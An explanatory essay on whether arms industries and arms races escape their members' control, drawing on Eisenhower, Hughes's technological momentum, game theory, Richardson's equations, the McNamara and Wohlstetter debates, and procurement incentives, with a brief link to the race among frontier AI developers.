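# Arms industries beyond their members' control, and the race to build AI

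## What does it mean for an arms industry to escape its members' control?

An arms industry consists of the private and state-owned firms, design bureaus, arsenals and laboratories that develop and make weapons. Historians and political scientists have argued for decades over whether such an industry can keep growing against the wishes of most of the people who run it, pay for it and work in it. Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave the best-known warning of this possibility three days before he left office as US president.

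Eisenhower gave the warning in a televised farewell address on 17 January 1961. The full text is in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. Until the Second World War, he said, the United States had no armaments industry, and makers of ploughshares could make swords when the country needed them. Now it had been "compelled to create a permanent armaments industry of vast proportions". He said that three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and that the country spent more each year on military security than the net income of all its corporations.

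Government, he went on, had to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex", by which he meant the combination of a huge military establishment and a large arms industry. Later writers have usually used the term for armed forces, arms makers and politicians whose interests in military spending support one another. The word "unsought" is important to the argument because influence doesn't always come from lobbying, as it does when a company lobbies for a bomber. A town whose largest employer is a missile plant has influence over its congressman even if nobody there ever writes to him.

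People quote Eisenhower's passage on science less often. He said research had become so expensive that a government contract was turning into a substitute for curiosity, and that federal money might come to dominate the country's scholars. He also warned of the "equal and opposite danger" that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". So he feared that either side might come to control the other. The government is vulnerable because it often has to rely on scientists to judge what they are proposing.

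Eisenhower's speech does not establish that the arms industry was beyond anyone's control. He called the need for the industry imperative, and he described the rise of misplaced power as a potential, without claiming that it had already happened. According to the National Archives commentary, he had slowed the push for higher defence spending over two terms, but the services and the industry expanded a great deal anyway, and he thought the growth necessary to counter the Soviet Union. He confessed to "a definite sense of disappointment" about disarmament. He wanted less military expansion than he got, but he also believed in the main reason for it.

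### Who decides what

Here, an institution's members are the people who make it act: engineers, managers, officers, officials, legislators and ministers. Procurement, the process by which a government specifies, funds and buys weapons, divides the decision among them. Typically, officers in the service that will use the weapon write the requirements, such as its range and the number they want. Engineers propose designs, and so tell the officers what is possible. Managers decide whether to bid, at what price, and how many people to hire. Officials compare the bids and write the contract. Legislators approve the money, often a year at a time. A minister or head of government can cancel the weapon, but must overrule people who know it better and take the blame if the threat turns out to be real.

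Each of these people decides one part of an arms build-up, mostly assuming that the others have done their own parts properly, but none of them decides whether the build-up will happen.

Large projects are messier than this sequence suggests. SAGE, the computerised air-defence system that the United States developed in the 1950s, involved committees from several disciplines, summer study groups, purpose-built laboratories, government agencies, private corporations and systems-engineering organisations, according to the historian of technology Thomas Hughes, quoted in Understanding Society's *Designing and managing large technologies* (2017). With that many participants, it can be hard to say afterwards who made which decisions.

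Engineers can also shape the requirements they are supposed to meet. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, recounts Donald MacKenzie's research on missile guidance. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pushed for the greatest possible accuracy partly because accuracy was a problem it knew how to solve, and it sometimes sacrificed reliability and low cost to get it. Other laboratories and manufacturers, working with government agencies, gave priority to reliability and cost. MacKenzie found that strategic aims influenced the guidance systems, which in turn influenced the aims. An officer who asks for a more accurate missile may therefore want it because of a laboratory's influence.

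### Three tests

A process has escaped its members' control when it passes all three of the following tests. Most of its members would prefer a different outcome (the preference test), none of them can secure that outcome alone without giving up more than they are willing to (the exit test), and the process continues after its original reason has weakened or gone (the persistence test).

The preference test concerns the outcomes members want, which their votes do not always reveal. An official can approve a missile every year and still prefer a world in which neither side has it. This test is also the hardest to apply, because nobody polls the members of a weapons programme, and a majority of the workforce is not the same as a majority of the people with any say. In practice, most of the evidence will concern ministers, senior officers, scientists and managers, because they left written records.

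The exit test needs care for a different reason. Almost anyone can resign, vote no or refuse a contract, so what matters is whether doing so would change the outcome and what consequences they would face. If "a cost they will bear" meant whatever consequences people turned out to accept, every programme that continued would count as having escaped. Anyone claiming escape therefore has to specify the consequences and who would impose them, such as voters, an employer or a rival state. A president who could cancel a bomber programme and face only a week of bad press has not lost control of it.

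Applying the persistence test requires knowing what reason officials gave for approving the programme and what they did once that reason no longer applied. Officials rarely admit that a weapon has no purpose. More often they find a new one, and sometimes it is a good one. A fair check is whether anyone would have started the programme for that new purpose, at that price, if the factory had not already been there.

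Three more familiar situations can look like escape from the outside. In the simplest, leaders want the weapons and get them, so the seemingly runaway industry is carrying out state policy that its critics dislike. In another, a minority who profit, such as shareholders or a military service protecting its budget, steer the programme while everyone else objects or is inattentive. The majority may be unhappy and fairly helpless, as in a true escape, but the minority is in control. In the third, a government has changed its mind, but the programme takes time to close. Shipyards have half-finished ships, contracts carry cancellation penalties, and deliveries can continue for years.

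| | Members' private views | When the original reason goes | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State policy | Leaders want the weapons | Leaders cancel, or adopt a new aim openly | An order from the top |
| Steering by those who profit | Beneficiaries want them; others object or pay no attention | Beneficiaries promote a new reason | Removing the profit or the access |
| Ordinary delay | Most accept that the programme should end | Spending falls as contracts run out | Time |
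| Escape from control | Most would prefer less, including many at the top and many who gain | New orders continue | A change that binds many members, or both rivals, at once |

Some kinds of evidence separate these better than others. Minutes, diaries and budget requests from the time are more reliable than memoirs, because people who built terrible weapons have a strong motive to remember having had doubts. A new contract that a government signs after the reason for a programme has lapsed is much stronger evidence than ten years of deliveries under an old one. Follow-on orders, the new contracts that governments give a producer as its current one ends, are still open to interpretation. They keep the production line and workforce going, and a minister may sign one because he cannot resist the pressure or because he sensibly wants to keep the factory for a later emergency. A single programme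 can also move between rows of the table, beginning as policy and ending as something hardly anyone wants.

### How a committee can choose what most of it rejects

A group can do what most of its members oppose without anyone cheating or giving orders. Suppose three officials must decide whether to build a missile, and all agree that they should build it if, and only if, the rival is building one and their missile would counter the rival's.

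| | The rival is building it | Our weapon would counter it | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three officials accept each premise, but only A accepts both, so only A favours building the missile. If the officials vote directly on whether to build it, they reject it. But if they vote on the premises and let the decision follow, they build it even though two of them oppose it.

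Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, presents it as a choice between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises can commit the group to a conclusion that most members reject. Voting on the conclusion respects the majority, but it leaves the officials on record as believing that the rival is building the missile, that a missile of their own would counter it, and that they should not build one. They would struggle to explain that position to a legislature.

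A cleverer voting rule would not get rid of the problem either. List and Pettit (2004) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem with majority voting on connected propositions is one instance of a more general impossibility they had proved two years earlier. Roughly, no rule can guarantee a consistent collective judgement on every proposition if it also accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, gives all members equal weight and treats all propositions alike.

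The clash does not always happen. If each of the three officials decided each premise by a coin toss, it would arise in 6 of the 64 equally likely combinations of opinion, a little under one in ten. For a very large committee deciding the same way, the figure approaches one in four. The clash cannot happen when the members can be ranked from hawk to dove in the same order on every question, because the person in the middle is then always on the winning side and holds consistent views. In the example, B doubts the weapon and C doubts the threat, so no such ranking exists.

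Weapons procurement is close to voting on each premise separately, because governments usually assign different premises to different people. Intelligence staff estimate what the rival is doing, and engineers and test officers estimate whether the weapon will work. When both reports reach a minister, the case for building the weapon can look settled even though hardly anyone who contributed to the reports would have backed it.

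However, the example applies only to groups that have some procedure for reaching a joint judgement. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on the theory of judgement aggregation, distinguishes bodies that have one, such as expert panels and courts, from a random crowd of pedestrians, which does not. A procurement board has such a procedure, but an industry of competing firms does not, and neither do two hostile states. Some theorists also take the dilemma to show that groups in general have attitudes distinct from their members', but this is disputed. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of that idea, finds no such separation between group and members, and treats the dilemma as a question of how to design institutions.

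The design reading seems more useful for weapons, and it shows that the example of the three officials is incomplete. They pass the preference test but do badly on the other two, because B and C could talk, call for a straight vote and cancel the missile the same day. Something else must keep a build-up going once people have noticed that they do not want it.

### What keeps a build-up going

Buzan and Herring (1998) use "arms dynamic" to mean all the factors that influence the nature of armed forces. They divide these factors into rivalry between states, domestic interests, and advances in technology.

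In a rivalry, one state arms, another responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to start. This can happen even when neither state is aggressive, because the steps one takes to protect itself make the other less secure, a problem known as the security dilemma. If rivalry is the main cause of a build-up, the build-up should grow and shrink with the rival's programme. A build-up driven by domestic interests follows budgets, elections and the gaps between contracts, and changes little when the rival eases off. If technology is the main cause, new weapons should appear as they become feasible, even in countries with no particular enemy.

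In *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics*, Buzan and Herring devote a chapter each to the models of rivalry and domestic structure, and treat technology mainly through how technological revolutions spread. This retreat from technology was deliberate. A review describes the book as a substantial reworking of one Buzan published in 1987, and approves of its attempt to avoid the earlier book's technological determinism, the belief that technology advances by its own logic and society has to follow.

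Still, technology does generate work for itself in a way that needs no determinism. Hughes gives a naval example. In the nineteenth century shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and then installed electric motors and lights. The iron and the motors disturbed the magnetic compass. Meanwhile better guns and powder had lengthened firing ranges, so that a small error in the compass became a large miss. Elmer Sperry and other inventors set about solving the problem, with research money that a growing arms race had made available, and by the eve of the First World War they had the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect. Hughes drew a general model from this: an improvement in one component upsets others, and repairing those keeps inventors busy for as long as anyone goes on improving anything. (The money also suggests that Eisenhower's picture of a country with no arms industry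 before the 1940s was too simple. What was new was the permanence and the scale.)

Hughes's better-known idea is technological momentum, which he set out in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electrification. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that social pressures and technical possibilities together determine the course of a large technology, rather than the technology driving itself. But as it grows, it gains mass. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) quotes Hughes's description of that mass as machines and structures, together with "business concerns, government agencies, professional societies, educational institutions and other organizations". These have "a perceptible rate of growth or velocity" and tend to carry the system further in the direction it is already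 going. In Hughes's scheme, a system reaches this stage roughly after invention, transfer to new places and growth, so momentum comes with age and size. Systems also absorb their surroundings as they expand. The essay *Momentum* gives the example of large companies that buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions.

In weapons, momentum means that a programme or build-up continues because of the institutions created for it, after its first reason has weakened or gone. The laboratory has staff to pay, the engineering school has a course to fill, and the service has officers who have spent their careers on one kind of ship. This is nearly the persistence test, stated as a cause. But momentum doesn't satisfy the preference test. Many people in the electricity business were delighted with its momentum, and an arms industry with momentum would not have escaped its members'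 control if they were content with it.

Hughes did not think momentum irresistible either. His favourite counter-example was Britain, where from 1882 Parliament passed laws protecting the boundaries of local government against large electrical networks. He reports that Greater London ended up with 65 electrical utilities and 49 different types of supply system, at high cost and to the despair of the engineers. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he described this as a culture defending itself. He also recounted how the US Navy could not adapt to Admiral Hyman Rickover's plan for a nuclear submarine, so Rickover created his own organisation inside it. One determined member did change the course of a very large institution, but he did so to introduce a new weapon, which does not show that he could have stopped an existing one as easily.

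Large systems also decline. Sovacool and colleagues extend Hughes's scheme with later phases in which managers reconfigure a system, outsiders contest it and it finally stagnates. Their cases include American streetcars and British coal. Hughes thought it took something on the scale of a war to break a system's momentum, while others have pointed to social movements and regulation. But war presumably adds to an arms industry's momentum, because it brings orders, so the nearest equivalent shock would be peace or an agreement with the rival.

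The case has come up again over artificial intelligence because leaders of some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have called for pacing while their companies keep competing to build the next model. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Governments increasingly treat such models as a source of national power, so each has a reason to want its own developers to stay ahead.

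## Why do rivals keep arming when both would prefer to stop?

In an arms race, each side adds weapons in response to what the other has or what it expects the other to have. Both governments can regret the race and still continue it, even if neither is foolish or aggressive. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple explanations, and they call for different remedies.

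### Two games that end in arming

In the prisoner's dilemma, two states each choose between restraint and arming without knowing what the other will do. The table shows each state's score for each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with State A's score first.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B doesn't arm, A scores 3 by not arming and 4 by arming. If B arms, A scores 1 by not arming and 2 by arming. So A does better by arming whatever B does. B's position is identical, so both arm and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 from mutual restraint. Better information doesn't help, because A would arm even if it knew that B would not.

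The assurance game swaps the top two scores, so a government likes mutual restraint best, perhaps because weapons are expensive and it has no use for a military advantage.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability p. On average, restraint is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The two are equal when p is 50%, and restraint is worth more when p is higher. Two governments that both want the best outcome can therefore arm simply because each thinks the other probably will.

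The 50% threshold depends on the scores, especially the score for being caught unarmed. If that score is −5 instead of 1, restraint is the better choice only when p is above 87.5%, so A will arm if it thinks the chance that B is arming is more than one in eight.

Rivals also face the same choice year after year, which makes restraint more feasible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state promises not to arm until the other does, and to arm permanently after that. A state that breaks the promise gains one point in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses one in every later year (2 instead of 3). A government does at least as well by keeping the promise if it values each year's score at least half as much as the previous year's. If the rival takes two years to notice the cheating, that threshold rises to about 71%, so slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain.

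An observer who sees two states arming cannot tell whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In both, the governments would prefer mutual restraint to the build-up, so it passes the preference test, at least for governments. Evidence of good intentions can be enough to end an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs some penalty for cheating.

### Weapons that look the same to a frightened neighbour

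Such distrust can start without an aggressor, a problem that the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. He traced it to the lack of any higher authority that could protect groups from one another. Because nobody in such a world ever feels entirely safe, he argued, groups keep gathering power with no natural stopping point.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether a state can tell from its rival's weapons if the rival is preparing to attack or to defend.

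| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Most dangerous, because states can protect themselves only by threatening others | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure at once |
| Observers can tell them apart | No dilemma, though aggression is still tempting; a build-up for attack gives warning | Safest |

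When preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack, a state that wants only safety can build fortifications and leave out the bridging equipment and transport that an invader would need. Its neighbours can then infer that it wants only safety, which raises p in the assurance game. Many weapons don't allow this inference because they serve both purposes, as a tank does when it can either retake a lost province or seize another state's.

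With nuclear weapons, defenses can be more threatening than offensive weapons. If each side's safety depends on its ability to retaliate, missile defenses around the other side's cities are alarming because they would weaken that retaliation. A missile that can destroy a city but is too inaccurate to hit a missile silo is less alarming because it is no use for a disarming first strike.

In 1957, analysts working for the US Navy estimated that retaliating against Soviet cities would take at most 1,000 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), while attacking Soviet strategic forces would take at least 10,000. In a 1960 follow-up study, they wrote that aiming at the enemy's weapons would "guarantee an unstable arms race", since American requirements would then rise with every weapon the enemy built. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter recounts these studies with some scorn in *Rivals,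 But No "Race"* (1974). He pointed out that the same reasoning applies to armies, yet no one has proposed preventing a tank race by aiming tanks only at villages.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, wanted to know whether mutual fear would settle down or run away. Let x be one country's yearly military spending and y its rival's. He assumed that three things change x:

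dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The left-hand side is the speed at which the country's spending is changing. The term ky is the reaction to the rival: the more the rival spends, the faster the country increases its own budget, and k measures how sensitive it is. The term ax is the drag from the cost of what the country already spends, which taxpayers and other ministries resent. The constant g stands for grievances and ambitions that have nothing to do with the rival's current budget. A lasting goodwill would make g negative. The rival follows the mirror image:

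dy/dt = kx − ay + g

If a is 1, g is 10 (in billions of dollars a year, say), and the two countries spend the same amount, then y = x and dx/dt = (k − 1)x + 10. Spending stops changing when dx/dt is zero, at x = 10/(1 − k).

| Sensitivity to the rival (k) | What happens to each country's spending |
|---|---|
| 0 | Settles at 10 |
| 0.5 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | Settles at 100 |
| 1 | Rises by 10 a year for ever |
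| Above 1 | Grows without limit, faster and faster |

Each country would spend 10 if it did not react to its rival. When k is 0.5, each responds to the other's 10 with another 5, to that 5 with 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. When k is 0.9, the responses are 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on, and the total is 100. Nine-tenths of each country's spending is then a reaction to the other's, even though neither country's grievance is any greater. Fast growth need not mean a runaway race. At k = 0.9, two countries starting from low budgets would take about seven years to cover half the distance to 100, and for much of that time an observer could easily think the growth had no limit.

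In practice no arms budget grows without limit, because a government has other uses for money, and at some point these must restrain arms spending more strongly. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) describes a study group that overlooked this. In 1958 the group reasoned that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million to destroy the Soviet ones. Wohlstetter noted that half a million missiles, at the going price, would have cost more than the American national product.

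Richardson knew that his equations left out judgement. He called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### McNamara's speech

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, came to a similar view. In 1962 he had privately advised President Kennedy to buy "twice what any reasonable person would say is required" in strategic forces, the long-range nuclear weapons and their defences. On 18 September 1967 he told an audience of editors in San Francisco that there was "a kind of mad momentum intrinsic to the development of all new nuclear weaponry". The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon quotes both passages in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

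McNamara described two mechanisms that drive arms build-ups. First, if a weapon works well, people in many places press for more of it than prudence requires. This pressure is domestic and could exist without any enemy. Second, an actual or realistically possible build-up by either superpower would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever its intentions. He called this the action-reaction phenomenon and said it fuelled the arms race.

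The speech shows how careful planning can feed the reaction. In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) defined American policy as keeping the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after a surprise first strike. He said planners must therefore assume "a worst plausible case". American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and he estimated that 400 of them could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. If both sides plan this way, each arms against a more dangerous rival than it expects to face.

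He applied the theory to anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. If the United States built a heavy ABM system, he said, the Soviets would have a strong motive to enlarge their offensive forces until they had cancelled it out. He had already estimated inside the government that, in a war the United States started, a $10 billion system might hold American deaths to 15 million if the Soviets had not responded to the system. The Soviets would therefore have to respond until they could kill about 80 million Americans, and the United States would then have to expand both its defences and its offensive forces.

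After making the case against missile defence, McNamara announced that the United States would deploy a system directed at China, and said that an agreement with the Soviet Union was no less urgent (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). The announcement was planned in advance. More than six weeks earlier, Rostow had described the draft speech to Johnson and reminded him that the "thin" system would also give American Minuteman missiles significant protection against a Soviet attack (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, 1967).

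A light system need not have provoked the Soviets as a heavy one would, so the speech did not flatly contradict itself. Still, Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls it the most puzzling event in the affair and looks for an explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics. McNamara understood the action-reaction problem as well as anyone in office and had influence with the president. He still could not keep the United States out of missile defence, probably in part because of domestic pressure, which rivalry models leave out.

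### Do real budgets behave like this?

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War. In *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939) he added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. Adding his two equations implies that the yearly increase in this total should rise in a straight line with the total.

| | Average total budget (£ million) | Increase over the year (£ million) |
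|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202 | 5.6 |
| 1910–11 | 210 | 10.1 |
| 1911–12 | 227 | 23.8 |
| 1912–13 | 264 | 50.3 |

The points fall almost exactly on a line. Each increase is within £2 million of 0.73 times the amount by which the total exceeded £194 million, so this excess roughly doubled every year.

The fit is striking, but it is a weak test because there are only four points and two adjustable numbers define the line. More seriously, adding the two alliances together hides how strongly each responded to the other. The slope of 0.73 is k minus a, so it cannot show how large k is. If each alliance had ignored the other and expanded its budget for its own reasons at the same accelerating rate, the totals would have fallen on the same line. Taken literally, the fit also makes g negative, which is hard to believe of Europe in 1909. It would mean that the two alliances bore each other a good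 deal of goodwill, and that they would have disarmed if their budgets had started about £5 million lower.

Economists have since tried to do better with longer series and separate figures for each country. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) surveys the difficulties. Two budgets may rise together because something else affects both, such as a war elsewhere, so a correlation does not show that one country is reacting to the other. Governments also respond to what they expect a rival to buy, and budgets do not include those expectations. The reaction may change when a government falls or an alliance ends, in which case a single value of k for forty years describes no actual period. Any two series that trend upwards will look related, so researchers have to test for a lasting link between them, called cointegration.

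Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, treat arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers, such as India and Pakistan today. On the whole, India and Pakistan have given the clearest statistical sign that each side reacts to the other. Estimates for most other pairs, including the superpowers, have been unstable and have depended a good deal on the years and the form of equation chosen. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, instead compare many countries at once, for 1988 to 2003. Such a comparison can show whether countries in threatening neighbourhoods spend more, but a spiral is a stronger claim because it requires each country's increase to cause its rival's next one.

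### Wohlstetter's fifty-one forecasts

Wohlstetter attacked the theory on other grounds. Its American supporters held that the United States habitually exaggerated future Soviet forces, built weapons to counter them, and so drove the Soviets to catch up. Their standard example was the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles that Americans feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist. Wohlstetter compared 51 newly declassified forecasts from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress, from 1962 to 1972, with what the Soviets later deployed. He preferred these statements to intelligence estimates because secretaries used them directly to justify programmes.

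| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Forecasts whose midpoint was too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

The top of the predicted range exceeded the actual number in only 9 of the 51 cases. The forecasts were worse for intercontinental missiles that the Soviets had not yet visibly begun to install. The actual increase in these missiles averaged three times the midpoint of the forecast. In 1965 McNamara saw no sign that the Soviets wanted a strategic force as large as the American one, but between October 1966 and October 1967 their operational intercontinental launchers increased from 340 to 720.

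American spending, meanwhile, was falling. Wohlstetter's second article shows that the strategic budget, in constant 1974 dollars, exceeded $19 billion in three peak years between 1956 and 1961 but was $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of the stockpile peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. He also used a fairer measure, which raises each weapon's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds, because a big bomb wastes much of its energy on ground it has already flattened. An eight-megaton bomb therefore counts as four one-megaton bombs. By that measure, American strategic forces were nearly twice as destructive in 1960 as in 1972. The number of offensive warheads rose by about half from the end of the 1950s, but their average yield fell by more than three-quarters.

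He also disputed the theory's logic. A government that expects a huge threat may decide that a response is futile, as McNamara did when he rejected a heavy ABM system. Underestimating a threat may lead a government to spend heavily on something that will not work, as the United States did in the early 1950s when it began large air defences on the assumption that intercontinental missiles were more than a decade away.

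New technology did not always increase spending. The Pentagon retired nearly 1,500 medium bombers as missiles arrived, and it cancelled a nuclear-powered aircraft after ten years and the XB-70 bomber after nine. It also put missiles in submarines and hardened silos, where they were harder to destroy in a first strike, which reduced the need to fire them quickly. These examples count against "mad momentum" as much as against action and reaction.

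### The replies

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, in comments printed with Wohlstetter's second article, said that he was attacking a view analysts did not hold, that overestimation was "invariable", and that his one quotation expressing it had no source. They thought Americans were usually slow to believe that the Soviets could invent a weapon, then too quick to assume they would mass-produce it, then surprised at how long production went on. The forecasts Wohlstetter studied came from the last stage.

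Their better point was that counting launchers leaves out what drove American decisions. In the same years the Pentagon expected Soviet missiles to become accurate, and to carry several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs), sooner than they did. It also overestimated Soviet missile defences, and used that estimate to justify American MIRVs. Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official who broadly sympathised with Wohlstetter, recalled one American estimate that the Soviets would deploy some 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 they had deployed fewer than 100 of the long-range type and no short-range interceptors with a clear missile-defence role.

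Nitze's account is the best evidence in the exchange, because it follows one reaction through several steps. The Americans expected a Soviet defence and built MIRVs to overwhelm it. The Soviets saw that the defence would fail against MIRVs and dropped most of it, but by then the United States had already built them.

The columnist Joseph Alsop praised Wohlstetter's article and thought the evidence of official over-optimism was even stronger than Wohlstetter had made it out to be. But he complained that the article left out how large a chance of national destruction a government may accept. People insure their houses against fires that are very unlikely, he argued, so a government that sees a 30% chance of national destruction should pay to remove it, even if the danger later proves imaginary. In terms of the assurance game, he was giving a very large negative score to being caught unarmed.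 His argument makes sense for one country, but it ignores the effect on the other, which must then spend more on arms to be as safe as before.

In 1975 Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official and later President Carter's arms negotiator, argued that the pursuit of advantage was senseless. He pictured the superpowers as apes "jogging in tandem on a treadmill to nowhere". He did not dispute Wohlstetter's scholarship, his grandson Paul S. Warnke writes in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019). He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programmes and go further if Moscow froze its own build-up. This would have tested which game the superpowers were playing, since a rival in an assurance game should respond to reassurance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, was more pessimistic. In a remark quoted by Arms Control Wonk, he said that the Soviets built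 up both when the United States did and when it slowed down. In Richardson's terms, Brown thought the Soviet k was close to zero and the Soviet g was large.

The fall in American spending is weaker evidence against the idea of rivalry than Wohlstetter supposed. Missiles last for years and cost less to keep than the fleets of bombers they replaced, so a country can buy a large force quickly, cut its budget and still be competing. The growth in Soviet spending after 1965 could also have been a late response to the American purchases of the early 1960s, since a five-year lag would make the two budgets move in opposite directions. But if the lag can be any length and the response can take any form, nearly every pattern of spending fits the theory. Wohlstetter rightly complained that "action-reaction" becomes a tautology if it covers responses that leave budgets the same or reduce them.

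### What rivalry explains by itself

The strategist Colin Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but added that each superpower was almost desperately attentive to the details of the other's programmes. That seems about right. Rivalry explains particular weapons well, such as MIRVs as a response to missile defences, and it explains why neither government would stop alone. On the exit test, a leader who disarms unilaterally gives up security, and because the rival imposes that loss, good management at home cannot remove it.

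Rivalry is a much weaker explanation for how much a country spends. The American strategic budget fell by nearly two-thirds while Soviet forces grew faster than the Pentagon had forecast, which should not have happened if countries were only reacting to their rivals.

Rivalry cannot explain a build-up that continues long after the threat has gone, or one that moves easily from one threat to another. In Richardson's model with k at 0.5, if a country's rival disarms completely, the country's own spending falls from 20 towards the 10 that its grievances support, and gets within 5% of that level in about three years. The games lead to a similar result, because a state with nothing to fear and nothing to gain has no reason to arm.

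The missile defence that McNamara announced is an example. The Pentagon had warned in 1967 that China might test a long-range missile within the year. Halperin and Stone put the first such test in 1973, and by 1974 the Pentagon expected only 20 to 30 Chinese intercontinental missiles before the end of the decade. By then the Nixon administration had replaced McNamara's system with Safeguard, which it justified with forecasts about a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, that also proved inaccurate. Both reasons came from the rivalry, but rivalry does not explain why the United States still wanted a missile defence after the first reason had weakened.

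## How does buying weapons create pressure to buy more?

Weapons outlast the threats that justified them partly because of how governments buy them. As procurement proceeds, more and more people gain a stake in the weapon, and once the early money has been spent, finishing usually looks cheaper than stopping. The C-5A, a giant transport aircraft that Lockheed built in Georgia for the US Air Force, shows where in the process these pressures arise.

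### One aircraft, from requirement to production

In the early 1960s the Air Force was the only serious customer for an aircraft that could carry tanks overseas, and only Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed competed to build it. A company that loses such a contest may wait ten years for another, so each bidder has a strong motive to promise a low price. The government is in a weak position too, because it cannot easily replace a supplier that leaves the business. Jacques Gansler, a defence consultant, told the Joint Committee on Defense Production (*Defense Industrial Base*, 1977) that some parts suppliers had become monopolists and that some prices had risen by 300 to 500% in a year. Large contractors have since become scarcer as well, with mergers turning 51 producers into five, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base*.

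Thomas Jones, chairman of the aircraft maker Northrop, told the same hearings that the Pentagon often budgeted from industry's own planning estimates, and that no contract held the companies to them. Pentagon slang for exploiting this is "front loading". In *Defense Power Games*, the defence analyst Franklin Spinney (1990) describes it as planting seed money for a new programme while playing down its future cost. He thought this favoured complicated weapons, because nobody can yet prove their cost estimates wrong. In the C-5A competition, the selection board preferred Boeing on technical grounds, but higher officials overruled it and chose Lockheed, which had bid less.

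By the end of the 1960s, Lockheed's C-5A transport plane was expected to cost about $2 billion more than the Air Force had planned. The contract was supposed to make Lockheed bear overruns, but a clause let the price of the second batch rise if the first cost too much. On many development contracts, the government pays the supplier's costs plus a fee. Suppose the target cost is $1 billion, the target fee is $80 million, and the supplier bears 20% of any overrun through a smaller fee. If the supplier spends $1.1 billion, the government reimburses all of it and still pays a $60 million fee, so the overrun costs the company $20 million and taxpayers $80 million.

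Fixed-price contracts do not always stop a military from buying weapons that still need fixing. Boeing builds the KC-46A refuelling tanker under such contracts, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), reports that the Air Force is still buying aircraft that will need redesigned refuelling equipment later. By January 2026 the Air Force had bought 173 tankers, of which Boeing had delivered 101, and it may buy up to 75 more. The programme office says that taking aircraft while fixing them is the fastest and cheapest way to get a fully capable fleet.

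Subcontracts give members of Congress a stake in weapons programmes. Spinney uses "political engineering" for the practice of spreading money and jobs over as many important congressional districts as possible, so that voters depend on a programme before its true cost becomes apparent. Park, Zhou and Zubairy (2025), in *Subcontracting in Federal Spending*, matched defence subcontracts to company records and found that subcontracting moves a substantial share of the money to regions other than those the prime contracts suggest. A wide spread of subcontracts does not prove that anyone planned it to win votes, because a complicated aircraft needs specialised suppliers wherever they happen to be.

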